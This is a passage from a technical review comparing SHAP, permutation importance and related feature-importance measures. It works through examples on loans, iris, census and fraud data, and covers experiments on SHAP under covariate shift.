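where the error is the label minus the prediction. Suppose the variance is 1 and an applicant's SHAP value is 2. If the prediction is correct, the XPER value is +5. If the true label is 0, the error is −2 and the XPER value is −3. The feature moves both predictions by the same amount, but it helps in one case and does damage in the other.

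Hué and colleagues tested XPER on 7,440 car loans from an international bank, after removing some borrowers at random to bring the default rate to 20%. They trained boosted trees on ten features. On the test data, the model had an AUC of 0.752, so it gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer about 75% of the time. An uninformative model would score 0.5. Loan size accounted for about 40% of the model's advantage over chance but only 28% of its SHAP importance. Car price accounted for more than twice as large a share of SHAP importance as of the advantage over chance.

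A measure that explains performance, such as XPER, can still disagree with permutation importance. Car price counted twice as much under permutation importance as under XPER, which put permutation importance closer to SHAP. Age, home ownership and monthly payments had almost no permutation importance, although they accounted for part of the performance under XPER. The paper describes the permutation scores as falls in accuracy in one place and as contributions to AUC in another, so the choice of metric may explain some of the difference. Overlap between features is another likely reason. The average loan was about €11,500 for a car worth €13,000, so the price of the car is a good guide to the size of the loan.

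A feature can also improve performance in one group and reduce it in another. When Hué and colleagues divided the borrowers into two clusters by their XPER values, car price contributed about 20% of the performance in one cluster and about −20% in the other. SHAP importance can't show this, since it is never negative. But XPER values depend on whether a borrower defaulted, so a lender couldn't use them to assign a new applicant to a cluster.

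XPER values can also change under covariate shift. In a simulation, Hué and colleagues raised the variance of one of three features from 1.3 to 3 in the test data. That feature's share of the AUC's advantage over chance rose, as we would expect from the small model when a feature's spread changes. The AUC fell, but overfitting may explain part of the drop because they compared shifted test rows with training rows.

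### When either feature is enough

In the small model, the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the other, but in many classifiers it does. Suppose a lender's classifier outputs 1 (flag) if an application shows missed payments or high debt, and 0 (no flag) otherwise. One applicant has both problems, and the background applicants have neither.

The first feature SHAP reveals raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a SHAP value of 0.5. But removing only the missed payments or only the high debt doesn't change the prediction, because the remaining feature still triggers the flag.

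If the rule instead requires both problems, the SHAP values are again 0.5 each. This time, removing either problem alone removes the flag.

| Rule | Effect of a feature on its own | SHAP value | Effect of removing only that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem triggers the flag | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only both together trigger it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call these three quantities the pure, partial and full effects. SHAP measures partial effects on the prediction, which split each interaction equally among the features involved. Permutation importance measures full effects on the loss, which count the whole interaction for every feature in it. Only the partial effects are sure to add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average.

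The two measures also differ if we add the product x₁x₂ to the small model. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the score is 5. SHAP splits the product equally between the two features, giving 3.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂. Setting x₁ to its average lowers the score by 4, and setting x₂ to its average lowers it by 2, because either change removes the whole product.

Interactions can be large in practice. Fumagalli and colleagues examined how much each feature contributed to the variance in a model's predictions of Californian house prices. Median income had almost no effect on its own but a strong effect when its interactions were included, mainly those with latitude and longitude.

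A covariate shift can move the two measures in opposite directions when features interact. Suppose missed payments and high debt are independent, and the labels follow the "either problem" rule exactly. The table shows each feature's importance as the problems become more common. SHAP uses a background with neither problem, and permutation importance is the fall in accuracy.

| Share of applicants with each problem | SHAP importance | Permutation importance |
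|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.495 | 0.018 |

SHAP importance rises because more applicants differ from the background. Permutation importance falls because most applicants now have a second problem that would keep them flagged without the first. A third feature whose importance stayed at 0.1 on both scales would remain last under SHAP but move to first under permutation importance.

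### When no row is near the threshold

A classifier's accuracy can also stop changing when its features are shuffled. Treat f = 3x₁ + x₂ as the log-odds of default, so the model predicts default when f is above zero. Suppose its predictions are always correct. In the original data, shuffling x₁ changes the predicted class of 47% of rows, and shuffling x₂ changes it for 14%. As shares of their total, these are 77% and 23%, close to SHAP's 75% and 25%. The 90/10 split therefore came from squared loss and doesn't apply to permutation importance in general.

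Now suppose x₁ rises by 5. The log-odds average 15, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and only about one row in a million falls below zero. Shuffling either feature among the new rows leaves almost every predicted class unchanged. In an ordinary test set, both features have a permutation importance of zero, so their shares are undefined. If a few rows do change class, the shares depend on which rows the test set includes.

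SHAP's response depends on its scale and its background.

| SHAP scale | Training background | New background |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 15.0 for x₁, 0.80 for x₂ | 2.39 for x₁, 0.80 for x₂ |
| Probability | about 0.5 to divide, nearly all to x₁ | close to zero for both |

With the training background, SHAP values show why the new applicants score so much higher than the old ones. With the new background, SHAP values in log-odds still differ between a score of 12 and a score of 18, although both mean near-certain default. SHAP must use both probabilities and the new background to show, as permutation importance does, that the features hardly affect the outcome for current applicants. Changing only the scale or only the background would leave a large gap between the two measures.

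### Correlated features share credit or lose it

Suppose that y = f again but x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP importance | 2.39 | 0.80 | 75 / 25 |
| Conditional SHAP importance | 1.84 | 1.56 | 54 / 46 |
| Ordinary permutation importance | 18 | 2 | 90 / 10 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 3.42 | 0.38 | 90 / 10 |

The correlation has no effect on interventional SHAP or ordinary shuffling, because both break the link between the features and the model is perfect and linear. Conditional SHAP moves credit towards x₂. If we know only x₂, we can guess that x₁ is about 0.9x₂, so the expected score is 3.7x₂. If we know only x₁, the expected score is 3.9x₁. On its own, x₂ is therefore almost as informative as x₁, and conditional SHAP gives it credit for that. Conditional shuffling gives no credit for information the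 features share, so it lowers both importance scores by 81%.

Fumagalli and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with four features, one of which was noise. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional pure effects were about as large for the noise feature as for the other three, while conditional full effects were small for all four.

Correlation also affects the ordinary measures because it affects what the model learns. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the training data and the label is 4x₁. The models 4x₁, 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ make identical predictions on this data, and training may produce any of them.

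| Model | SHAP importance, as a multiple of 0.80 | Permutation importance | Importance when both are shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ | 4 and 0 | 32 and 0 | 32 |
| 3x₁ + x₂ | 3 and 1 | 18 and 2 | 32 |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 2 and 2 | 8 and 8 | 32 |

SHAP splits the credit between the copies, but their total stays at 4. Their total permutation importance falls from 32 to 16 when the model uses both copies equally. If the model also has an independent feature with a coefficient of 3, the copies' combined score is higher than that feature's under SHAP (4 to 3) but lower under permutation importance (16 to 18). Shuffling the copies together restores their full permutation score of 32.

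Covariate shift doesn't always affect SHAP more than permutation importance. Suppose the model is 3x₁ + x₂, and x₂, which used to copy x₁, becomes independent of it in the new data while the label remains 4x₁. Each feature on its own has the same distribution as before, so SHAP importance stays at 75% and 25%. The permutation importance of x₂ falls from 2 to zero, that of x₁ rises from 18 to 24, and the model's loss rises from 0 to 2. The loss rises because using x₂ in place of x₁ causes errors once the two features differ. A spurious feature could easily arise this way in real data.

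Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tested how much correlation between features matters when there are many of them. *Explainability in machine learning*, their post on a blog for Bank of England staff, describes simulations with 50,000 rows, 50 features and a label that was a linear combination of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and compared the rankings from SHAP, permutation importance and two other methods with the true coefficients, and they repeated the test 500 times. With independent features, the rankings were almost perfect. With a median absolute correlation of only about 0.20, the typical rank correlation for the top ten features fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. Features among the true top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

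These results are a strong reason not to use either measure to find the real drivers of an outcome. They are weaker evidence that the measures misdescribe the models, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the formula behind the data. If a forest had learned to use a stand-in for a real driver, SHAP's ranking would score lower on this test even if it described the forest perfectly. Ordinary shuffling can also inflate the scores of correlated features by making a model extrapolate. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features and reporting importance for each group, which addresses split credit, though they acknowledge that defining the groups can be a research task in itself.

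The problem remains when importance is measured from performance instead of predictions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and a label that depended on only one of them. SAGE still gave the irrelevant feature some importance. If SAGE fills in absent features conditionally, that feature's theoretical share is half the squared correlation, or 18%. The feature has some predictive power on its own, and the Shapley formula includes this even though the feature adds none once the other is known.

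Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of predicting house prices from floor area and the number of rooms, which carry much of the same information. Someone who wants each feature's unique contribution should discount both, but there is no reason to do so if the only goal is to learn which features help predict the price.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

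Several causes can contribute to the gap at once, so it helps to change one thing at a time and see how much the gap shrinks. The table lists a symptom and a check for each cause.

| Cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values against squares | Similar order, but permutation importance is more concentrated at the top | Average the squared SHAP values, or use absolute error for permutation importance |
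| Prediction against performance | High SHAP importance, permutation importance near zero | Shuffle again and measure the change in output; if it is large, the feature moves predictions without improving them |
| Outdated background data | SHAP ranking changes after a shift, permutation ranking doesn't | Look for signed SHAP averages far from zero, then recompute with recent background rows |
| Concept shift | SHAP importance is stable, loss rises, and some permutation scores fall or turn negative | Compare raw permutation scores on old and new labelled rows |
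| Interaction | Clear SHAP values, but changing one feature does nothing, or changes the output by much more than its SHAP value | Change the features together as well as separately |
| Saturation | Permutation importance near zero for every feature, large SHAP values in log-odds | Count the rows that change class, then compute SHAP in probabilities with recent background rows |
| Correlated features | Several related features with middling or low scores | Shuffle the group together and add up its SHAP values within each row |
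| Extrapolation | Extreme or erratic predictions on altered rows | Restrict the shuffle to realistic values |

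## SHAP against scaled test data on five tabular datasets

The iris comparison is part of a larger experiment, an early attempt to measure how closely SHAP agrees with test scaling. Dineen and colleagues first published it in conference proceedings in 2023. They call SHAP importance on the original data the "static" case and the effect of altering the test data the "dynamic" case. They wanted to know whether static explanations would still hold after deployment, when the inputs may have changed.

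### An earlier test on loans

The same four researchers had already tried the idea on a single dataset. In *Model Interpretation and Explainability towards Creating Transparency in Prediction Models* (2020), Dolk, Kridel and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish good loans from bad, using a balanced set of 20,000 LendingClub loans. They then multiplied one feature at a time in the held-out loans by constants from 0.5 to 1.5 and compared the change in the predictions with SHAP's ranking.

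SHAP's rankings matched the effects of scaling most closely for logistic regression, followed by the neural network. Scaling total payment, last payment and instalment size changed the neural network's predictions most, in the same order as SHAP's top three. In the random forest, SHAP ranked the last payment second, but scaling it hardly changed the predictions. The boosted trees' reported probability fell from 0.53 to 0.21 when every interest rate was 10% lower, but it also fell, to 0.43, when every rate was 10% higher. Dolk and colleagues expected such reversals to cause problems in deployment. Unrealistic rows may have caused this reversal, because each loan kept its grade, another indicator of risk, when its interest rate changed.

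They concluded that there was a "discontinuity" between static and dynamic explanations. That is a strong word for these results, since they also called most responses to numeric features broadly consistent with SHAP.

The later experiment also scaled the test data, but it measured the change in performance instead of the change in predictions. This added another difference between the two methods, because SHAP explains a prediction whether or not it is correct.

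### How the scaling score works

The trained model stays fixed. For each numeric feature, the algorithm multiplies the whole test column by a constant p between 0 and 2, runs the model, and records its performance m(p). Performance can be accuracy, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) or F1, which combines precision and recall. The algorithm then takes a weighted average over all the constants:

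w(p) = 1 − |1 − p|

W = Σ w(p) × m(p) / Σ w(p)

The importance share of feature j is the distance between its weighted average and the original performance, divided by the total for all features:

importance share of j = |m(1) − Wⱼ| / Σₖ |m(1) − Wₖ|

Dineen and colleagues illustrate the weighted average with five constants. The last column below is added to show where the score comes from.

| p | Weight | Performance | Weight × performance | Weight × fall in performance |
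|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0046 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.4150 | 0.0650 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9600 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.3500 | 0.1300 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.0036 | 0.0060 |
| Total | 2.02 | | 1.7336 | 0.2056 |

The weighted average is 1.7336 / 2.02, or about 0.858. The paper gives 0.863, a small error that doesn't affect the method. The feature's score before conversion to a share is 0.96 − 0.858, or 0.102.

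Half of the weight goes to p = 1, where nothing has changed, but this doesn't affect the shares because it shrinks every feature's score by the same factor. The low weights at the ends matter more, because multiplying by 0.01 or 1.99 does the most damage in this example, yet 95% of the score comes from 0.5 and 1.5. Dineen and colleagues conclude that even extreme perturbations don't drastically change the importance scores in datasets with few features, but their weights remove most of the influence of those perturbations.

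The algorithm also takes the absolute value after averaging, so gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a fraud model has a precision of 0.70. Multiplying the transaction amount by 1.5 makes the model flag more legitimate transactions and lowers precision to 0.60, while multiplying by 0.5 raises precision to 0.80. The weighted average is still 0.70, so the transaction amount gets an importance of zero.

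For yes/no features, p changes how many rows have a "yes", and p = 2 doubles the number. If 2% of people work in farming, doubling alters only 2% of the rows, so accuracy can change by at most two percentage points. Scaling a numeric column, however, can alter every row.

The printed pseudocode for yes/no features doesn't match this description. When p is above 1, it uses the factor 2 − p instead of p − 1. If the factor sets how many rows to switch to "yes", the pseudocode adds the fewest "yes" rows at p = 2, where their number should double. Unlike the 2020 study, the pseudocode also doesn't switch off a person's old category, so someone could end up with two occupations. If the software followed the pseudocode, these problems would affect the census and fraud results but not those for the other three datasets, which have only numeric features.

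To calculate each feature's share of SHAP importance, Dineen and colleagues added up its absolute SHAP values for the correct class and divided by the total. They summarised the background data with k-means, a shortcut that Hwang and colleagues found can change which features rank first. Dineen and colleagues compared the SHAP shares with those from the scaled test data using cosine similarity and top-k Jaccard overlap.

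### Agreement on most models, with sharp exceptions

The five datasets covered irises, breast tumours, wines, US census records and synthetic transactions that J.P. Morgan modelled on real fraud data. The census task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the cosine similarities between SHAP shares and scaling shares. The first four rows use accuracy to measure performance. The nearest neighbours method classifies a data point using the most similar points in the training data.

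| Dataset | Neural network | Logistic regression | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Breast cancer | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Census | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic fraud | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With a different performance measure, the values stayed between 0.41 and 0.50 for the boosted trees on the cancer data and between 0.49 and 0.51 for the neural network on the census data.

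Dineen and colleagues report "a moderate to high level of consensus" between the two views. But they also say that explanations shifted repeatedly between the static and dynamic cases, which raises questions about trustworthiness, particularly in highly regulated industries. In the table, the typical cosine supports the first statement and the lowest ones support the second.

They also state that logistic regression had the highest average similarity and the lowest variance, but their figures support only the second claim. Averaged over the first four datasets and all four performance measures, similarity was 0.87 for nearest neighbours, 0.84 for logistic regression, 0.80 for the random forest, 0.79 for the boosted trees and 0.77 for the neural network. The result therefore isn't evidence that the linear model had the most consistent explanations.

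The choice of performance measure mattered more than Dineen and colleagues suggest when they describe its effect as marginal except in a few cases. On the iris, cancer and wine data, the cosines for accuracy and recall are identical for every model. Recall was probably averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, which always makes it equal to accuracy, so only three of the four measures were distinct on those datasets. On the census data, replacing accuracy with precision cut the cosine from 0.90 to 0.26 for nearest neighbours and from 0.80 to 0.55 for logistic regression. This can happen without any change in the model or the SHAP values, possibly because gains and losses cancel out, as in the fraud example.

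### Scaling moves sepals further than petals

In the iris data, SHAP assigned most of the importance to petal length and petal width. Scaling petal length in the test data had no effect on the neural network, and sepal length took over most of petal length's share of the importance. Multiplying by 1.5 changes some measurements much more than others, though Dineen and colleagues treat the difference in results as a conflict between explanations.

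The averages and standard deviations below come from *Toy datasets*, a documentation page for scikit-learn, the library that supplies the data. The last column shows the average change in output that test scaling would produce in an invented linear model when each measurement is multiplied by 1.5. In this model, a change of one standard deviation in any measurement moves the output by the same amount.

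| Measurement | Average (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Average move, in standard deviations | Scaling share in the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 5.84 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Sepal width | 3.05 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 40% |
| Petal length | 3.76 | 1.76 | 1.1 | 12% |
| Petal width | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 9% |

SHAP would give each measurement in this model about 25%. Test scaling gives the two sepal measurements 79% together, because sepals vary little compared with their average size. The scaled sepals are also unlike any in the training data. Sepal lengths in the dataset range from 4.3 to 7.9 cm, so halving them makes every sepal shorter than the shortest real one.

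This calculation assumes that the model's inputs were in centimetres. If Dineen and colleagues had standardised the measurements first, multiplying by 1.5 would have moved each feature by roughly the same amount, about 0.4 standard deviations for a bell-shaped distribution, and the contrast would need another explanation. They don't mention standardising, and they report little data cleaning in their appendix, so they probably used the raw measurements.

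The size of the perturbation can therefore explain why sepal length gained importance, but not why petal length lost all of its importance, since a move of 1.1 standard deviations is still large. A more likely reason is that the network could rely on petal width instead. Both petal measurements have a correlation of about 0.95 with the species, so a network that uses both may still classify a flower correctly when only one of them changes. Accuracy is also a coarse measure here, because a fifth of the data is only 30 flowers and the score changes only if the network's prediction changes for at least one of them. Measuring the change in the network's probabilities would show whether petal length had no effect.

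This switch barely lowers the cosine, which was still 0.83 for the neural network. Suppose, for example, that SHAP gives petal width 60%, petal length 30% and each sepal measurement 5%, while scaling gives petal width 60%, sepal length 30%, sepal width 10% and petal length nothing. The cosine is 0.83 even though SHAP's second most important feature has dropped to zero. Dineen and colleagues use a similar pair of top-two lists to illustrate Jaccard overlap. Their lists share only petal width, so the overlap is 0.33, slightly below the average of 0.39 for two random pairs drawn from four features.

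### High and low cosines are both hard to read

The boosted trees on the cancer data and the neural network on the census data scored close to 0.5, the chance level for exponentially distributed importance scores. However, that level falls when a few features hold most of the importance. If the census data had 100 columns after encoding, and each method divided its importance equally among ten of them, two unrelated sets of shares would have an average cosine of only 0.1, and 0.5 would be clear evidence of agreement. Without the individual shares, there is no way to tell whether the two scores are above chance.

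The cosine can also be high when the two methods agree on little besides one dominant feature. Dineen and colleagues report that the transaction amount provided more than half of the predictive power in the fraud data. If one feature has 60% of the total importance under both methods, the cosine is at least 0.69, even if the methods disagree completely about the other features. With 95%, it is at least 0.997.

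This may be why nearest neighbours did so well. The method measures how far apart rows are, so a column with large numbers can outweigh the others. *Census income classification with scikit-learn*, an example in the SHAP documentation, demonstrates this by multiplying the occupation codes in the census data by 1,000. Occupation then dominated the SHAP values of a nearest-neighbours model. When the model was retrained on standardised features, marital status ranked first.

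The wine data has the same imbalance without any deliberate change. Proline, a chemical in the wine, has a standard deviation of 315, while the next largest, for magnesium, is 14.3. An unstandardised nearest-neighbours model would compare wines almost entirely by proline. SHAP and test scaling would probably both reveal this reliance, but they would be agreeing about a poorly prepared model.

Dineen and colleagues attribute the neural network's cosine of 0.43 on the fraud data to a shortage of fraudulent examples. They had balanced the data to have equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine transactions, which left 3,430 rows, and the network was right only 58% of the time. But poor accuracy alone can't explain the low cosine, because the nearest-neighbours model was also right 58% of the time and had a cosine of 0.99.

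The Jaccard overlaps support consensus better, though not on every dataset. For the wine, cancer and census data, every model's top-ten overlap was above 0.5, with an average of 0.84. The wine data has only 13 features, so any two top-ten lists would overlap by more than 0.5. An overlap that high is informative for the cancer data, which has 30 features. In the fraud data, the average overlap was close to 0.8 for lists of up to ten features. Dineen and colleagues say these lists covered no more than a quarter of the columns, which implies at least 40 columns and a chance level of at most about 0.14. The two methods therefore picked out many of the same fraud features, even if they weighted them differently.

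### One neural network, two very different scores

To see whether more data brings the methods closer, Dineen and colleagues trained the neural network on census samples of different sizes.

| Rows | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

They see a trend towards agreement but say the evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that more data produces more similar explanations. Their caution is justified because, although a straight line explains 58% of the variation, six unrelated points would show a linear trend at least that strong about 8% of the time.

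A bigger problem is that the cosine was 0.51 in the main experiment, which used the same kind of model, the same dataset and the same performance measure. The sample closest in size to the full dataset of 48,842 rows had 32,000 rows and scored 0.87. The paper doesn't explain the gap. A different random split, different starting weights in the network or a different k-means background could all have contributed. If repeat runs can differ by 0.36, that variation is enough to explain both the dip to 0.49 and the low score in the main table.

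The boosted trees scored 0.69 on the census data with accuracy and 0.77 with recall, which may also be a sign of noise. If Dineen and colleagues calculated recall as they seem to have done for the other datasets, the two scores should have been identical, and the 0.08 gap would come from differences between runs.

They also suggest that the census scores are low because the data has many features, most of them yes/no. This may be part of the reason, especially given the doubts about how the algorithm handles such features. But the fraud data also has many columns from encoded categories, and four of its five models scored 0.88 or higher.

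Scaling also has a weakness on the census data, because most people have no capital gains and multiplying zero by 1.5 leaves it unchanged. Shuffling could replace some of those zeros with large gains. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) compared permutation importance, Shapley values and a measure called contextual importance on the same census data, using boosted trees. Contextual importance, which measures how much the output can change as a feature varies, gave capital gains and losses much more weight than the other measures did. Shapley values favoured marital status, which the paper described as difficult to explain. The results were averaged over 50 runs, so these differences are less likely to come from a single unusual model.

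The low cosine for boosted trees on the cancer data also needs repeat runs. The 30 features are the mean, the standard error and the "worst" value (the mean of the three largest) of ten measurements, so many of them are near-copies. *The Attribution Impossibility* trained 50 models on this dataset and found that the SHAP order of worst perimeter and worst area flipped in 48% of cases. Although retraining doesn't by itself explain why two methods disagree about one fixed model, it can change how the model divides its reliance between near-copies, which affects how far accuracy falls when only one of them is scaled. A cosine from a single set of boosted trees may therefore not hold for boosted trees in general.

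### What a better-controlled test looks like

No one appears to have published a direct replication. The closest thing to a better-controlled version is Balfaqih and Arief's freight experiment, which standardised the features, retrained every model and compared SHAP with a random baseline. They replaced the features SHAP ranked highest with their training averages and measured how much the predicted probability of air transport changed.

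| Features replaced | Average change in probability | Predictions that changed class |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Of the 47 features, 43 were yes/no features, for which an average can be an impossible value. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data instead of averages. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP's top five features and 5.9 points for random features. SHAP's ranking beat all 20 random orders in each of the 120 combinations of model and training run.

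This is stronger evidence than the cosines that altering features with high SHAP importance affects the predictions. But the test is also easier to pass. Most of the 47 features barely affected the predictions, so five random ones are a weak baseline, and replacing five features together can't show whether SHAP ranks them correctly. The test also measures changes in output, which are closer to what SHAP explains than a fall in accuracy would be.

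A rerun of the scaling experiment should move every numeric feature up and down by the same number of standard deviations. If sepal length then loses most of its importance, the original contrast came from the size of the perturbation. Recording changes in predicted probabilities as well as accuracy would show whether petal length affects the network's output without changing any predicted classes. The rerun should score upward and downward shifts separately, so that a gain in one direction can't hide a loss in the other.

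The rerun should also use several data splits and retrain each model many times. Running SHAP and the perturbation repeatedly on each trained model, as Patel did for SHAP, would measure the noise. Random background rows would avoid the distortions of k-means, and standardised inputs would stop one column from dominating the nearest-neighbours model. For the census data, all the columns for one category, such as occupation, should change together. Publishing the individual shares would let readers calculate the chance level.

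The most important change would be to compute SHAP on the scaled rows too. Dineen and colleagues compare SHAP on the original data with a performance score on altered data, so a difference between them could come from the method or from the data. In the iris data, a flower's sepal length is typically about 0.7 cm from the mean. Multiplying the sepal lengths by 1.5 raises their mean to 2.92 cm above the original mean. In a linear model with the original background data, the SHAP importance of sepal length would rise about fourfold. SHAP might have shown the growing influence of sepal length if it had been computed on the same scaled flowers.

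## Experiments on classifiers whose input data shifted

Unlike Dineen and colleagues, two groups computed a fixed classifier's SHAP values before and after a shift, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Mougan and colleagues recommend SHAP values as a sensitive way to detect when a shift affects a model. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, warn that SHAP rankings can stay the same while the model's performance falls sharply.

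### A detector for changes in SHAP values

Mougan and colleagues define explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of a model's SHAP values on old data and on new data. Their detector works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on old data and keep it fixed.
2. Compute SHAP values for old rows that the classifier didn't train on, and for the new rows.
3. Mark each row of SHAP values as old or new.
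4. Train a second classifier, the detector, on half of the marked rows to tell old from new.
5. Measure the detector's AUC on the other half. An AUC near 0.5 means that the old and new SHAP values look alike to the detector, and a higher AUC indicates explanation shift.

The detector is usually a logistic regression, and its coefficients show which features' SHAP values have changed. The method needs no labels, so a lender could use it as soon as new applications arrive.

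In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict the product of two independent, normally distributed features. They then drew new data in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected no change in either feature (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for both.

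The SHAP values change because the model depends on an interaction. If the model has learned the product exactly, each feature's SHAP value is x₁x₂/2, which averages zero when the features are independent and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.2. With 50,000 rows in each dataset, even a modest gap of about eight percentage points between the cumulative distributions produces these tiny p-values.

This comparison also favours SHAP, because a test of one feature at a time can't detect a change in correlation. The model's predictions had changed too, so comparing old and new predictions could have detected the shift without SHAP values. Mougan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by increasing a shift gradually and checking how closely each measure followed it. In a simulation, they raised the correlation between two features. In US income data, they trained models on white people only, then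 added a growing share of people from another racial group. The models did not use race as a feature. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the size of the shift.

| Measure | Simulation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on SHAP values | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
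| Detector on raw features | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Separate test of each feature | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Change in the SHAP ranking | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The SHAP detector did well throughout, but the distance between predictions did nearly as well. Raw features may have done poorly in the simulation because of the choice of detector. A logistic regression can't separate two sets of rows that differ only in how their features are correlated, though a more flexible detector could.

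SHAP has a clearer advantage over monitoring the inputs when the model ignores the feature that shifts. Mougan and colleagues added 1 to a feature that had no relation to the label. A test of the feature itself detected the change, but tests of the predictions and SHAP values did not, so monitoring either the predictions or the SHAP values would have avoided a false alarm.

To show an advantage of monitoring SHAP values over monitoring predictions, Mougan and colleagues used the earlier example of the model x₁ + x₂, whose two features exchange distributions. In the old data, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2, so the predictions have a triangular distribution between 1 and 3 both before and after the swap (the paper calls it uniform). They also report a simulation in which the predictions stayed the same and the SHAP values changed. This is puzzling if they used boosted trees, as in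 their other simulations, because trees can't extend a trend beyond the training data and would predict about 2 for every new row. The example is sound for a model that has learned the exact sum.

The detector can also identify the features involved. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on the 2014 census data for California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared the model's SHAP values on that data with its SHAP values for several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. California in 2018 was closest to the original data and Puerto Rico was furthest from it. Place of birth most distinguished Puerto Rico's SHAP values from the original ones.

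Explanation shift depends on the model as well as the data. Decision trees with one or two levels showed almost none when a new group appeared, while deeper trees showed more. With a linear model, SHAP values are rescaled features, so a logistic regression detector learns much the same from them as from the raw data. SHAP values therefore add more to what the raw data show when the model is complex.

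None of these experiments shows that the detector can identify a failing model. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect concept shift, since SHAP doesn't use labels, and that it can't predict a loss of performance. A high AUC for Puerto Rico means the model's SHAP values differ there, but its predictions could still be accurate.

### Stable rankings and falling performance

Zafar and colleagues tested whether SHAP rankings reveal a loss of performance. They trained random forests and boosted trees on four public datasets and one synthetic dataset, altered the test rows, and reran the same models. The public datasets covered criminal defendants (COMPAS), German credit applicants, crime in US communities, and consumer spending.

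They altered the data in two ways. For "Gaussian noise", they added random values with a variance of 1 to the features. For "uniform noise", they multiplied the features by random factors between 1.5 and 3.5, then moved them up or down by an amount meant to reduce performance substantially. The second method resembles test scaling but changes many features at once. The rows kept their original labels in both cases, so the experiment simulates corrupted inputs rather than pure covariate shift.

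For each model, they ranked the features by SHAP importance on the original and altered test rows. The table shows some of the results for the top five features.

| Dataset and model | Noise | AUC before | AUC after | Features in both top fives | Features in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random forest | Gaussian | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 | 5 |
| Synthetic, boosted trees | Gaussian | 0.960 | 0.840 | 4 | 4 |
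| Synthetic, random forest | uniform | 0.947 | 0.908 | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic, boosted trees | uniform | 0.960 | 0.926 | 2 | 2 |
| Spending, boosted trees | uniform | 0.854 | 0.795 | 5 | 5 |
| Crime, boosted trees | uniform | 0.894 | 0.814 | 4 | 1 |

The first row supports their warning, because the forest's AUC fell by a tenth while its top five SHAP features stayed in the same order. On the crime data with uniform noise, however, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.811, and only one of its top three features remained in the top three. On the synthetic data, uniform noise reduced the AUC less than Gaussian noise did but changed the rankings more. A change in the SHAP ranking was therefore a poor guide to how much performance had fallen.

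The small model from earlier, 3x₁ + x₂, shows how a feature ranking can stay the same when accuracy falls sharply. Suppose the label is exactly 3x₁ + x₂, and random noise with a variance of 1 is added to both features in the test data. The noise spreads out each feature's values, which raises both SHAP importances by 41% but leaves their shares at 75% and 25%. The squared loss rises from 0 to 10, the same as the loss from always predicting the average label.

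Permutation importance doesn't reveal the drop in accuracy either. Its scores are still 18 and 2, because shuffling a corrupted feature adds as much to the loss as shuffling the clean one did. Both methods describe how much the model relies on each feature relative to the others, which can stay the same when noise affects all the features. An analyst therefore has to measure accuracy directly to detect the drop.

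Zafar and colleagues tested only one shift that they didn't create themselves, and it was milder. They trained models on consumer spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.845, and its top five SHAP features stayed in the same order. The boosted trees' AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.829, and two of their top five SHAP features kept their positions.

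### A rise in false positives on COMPAS

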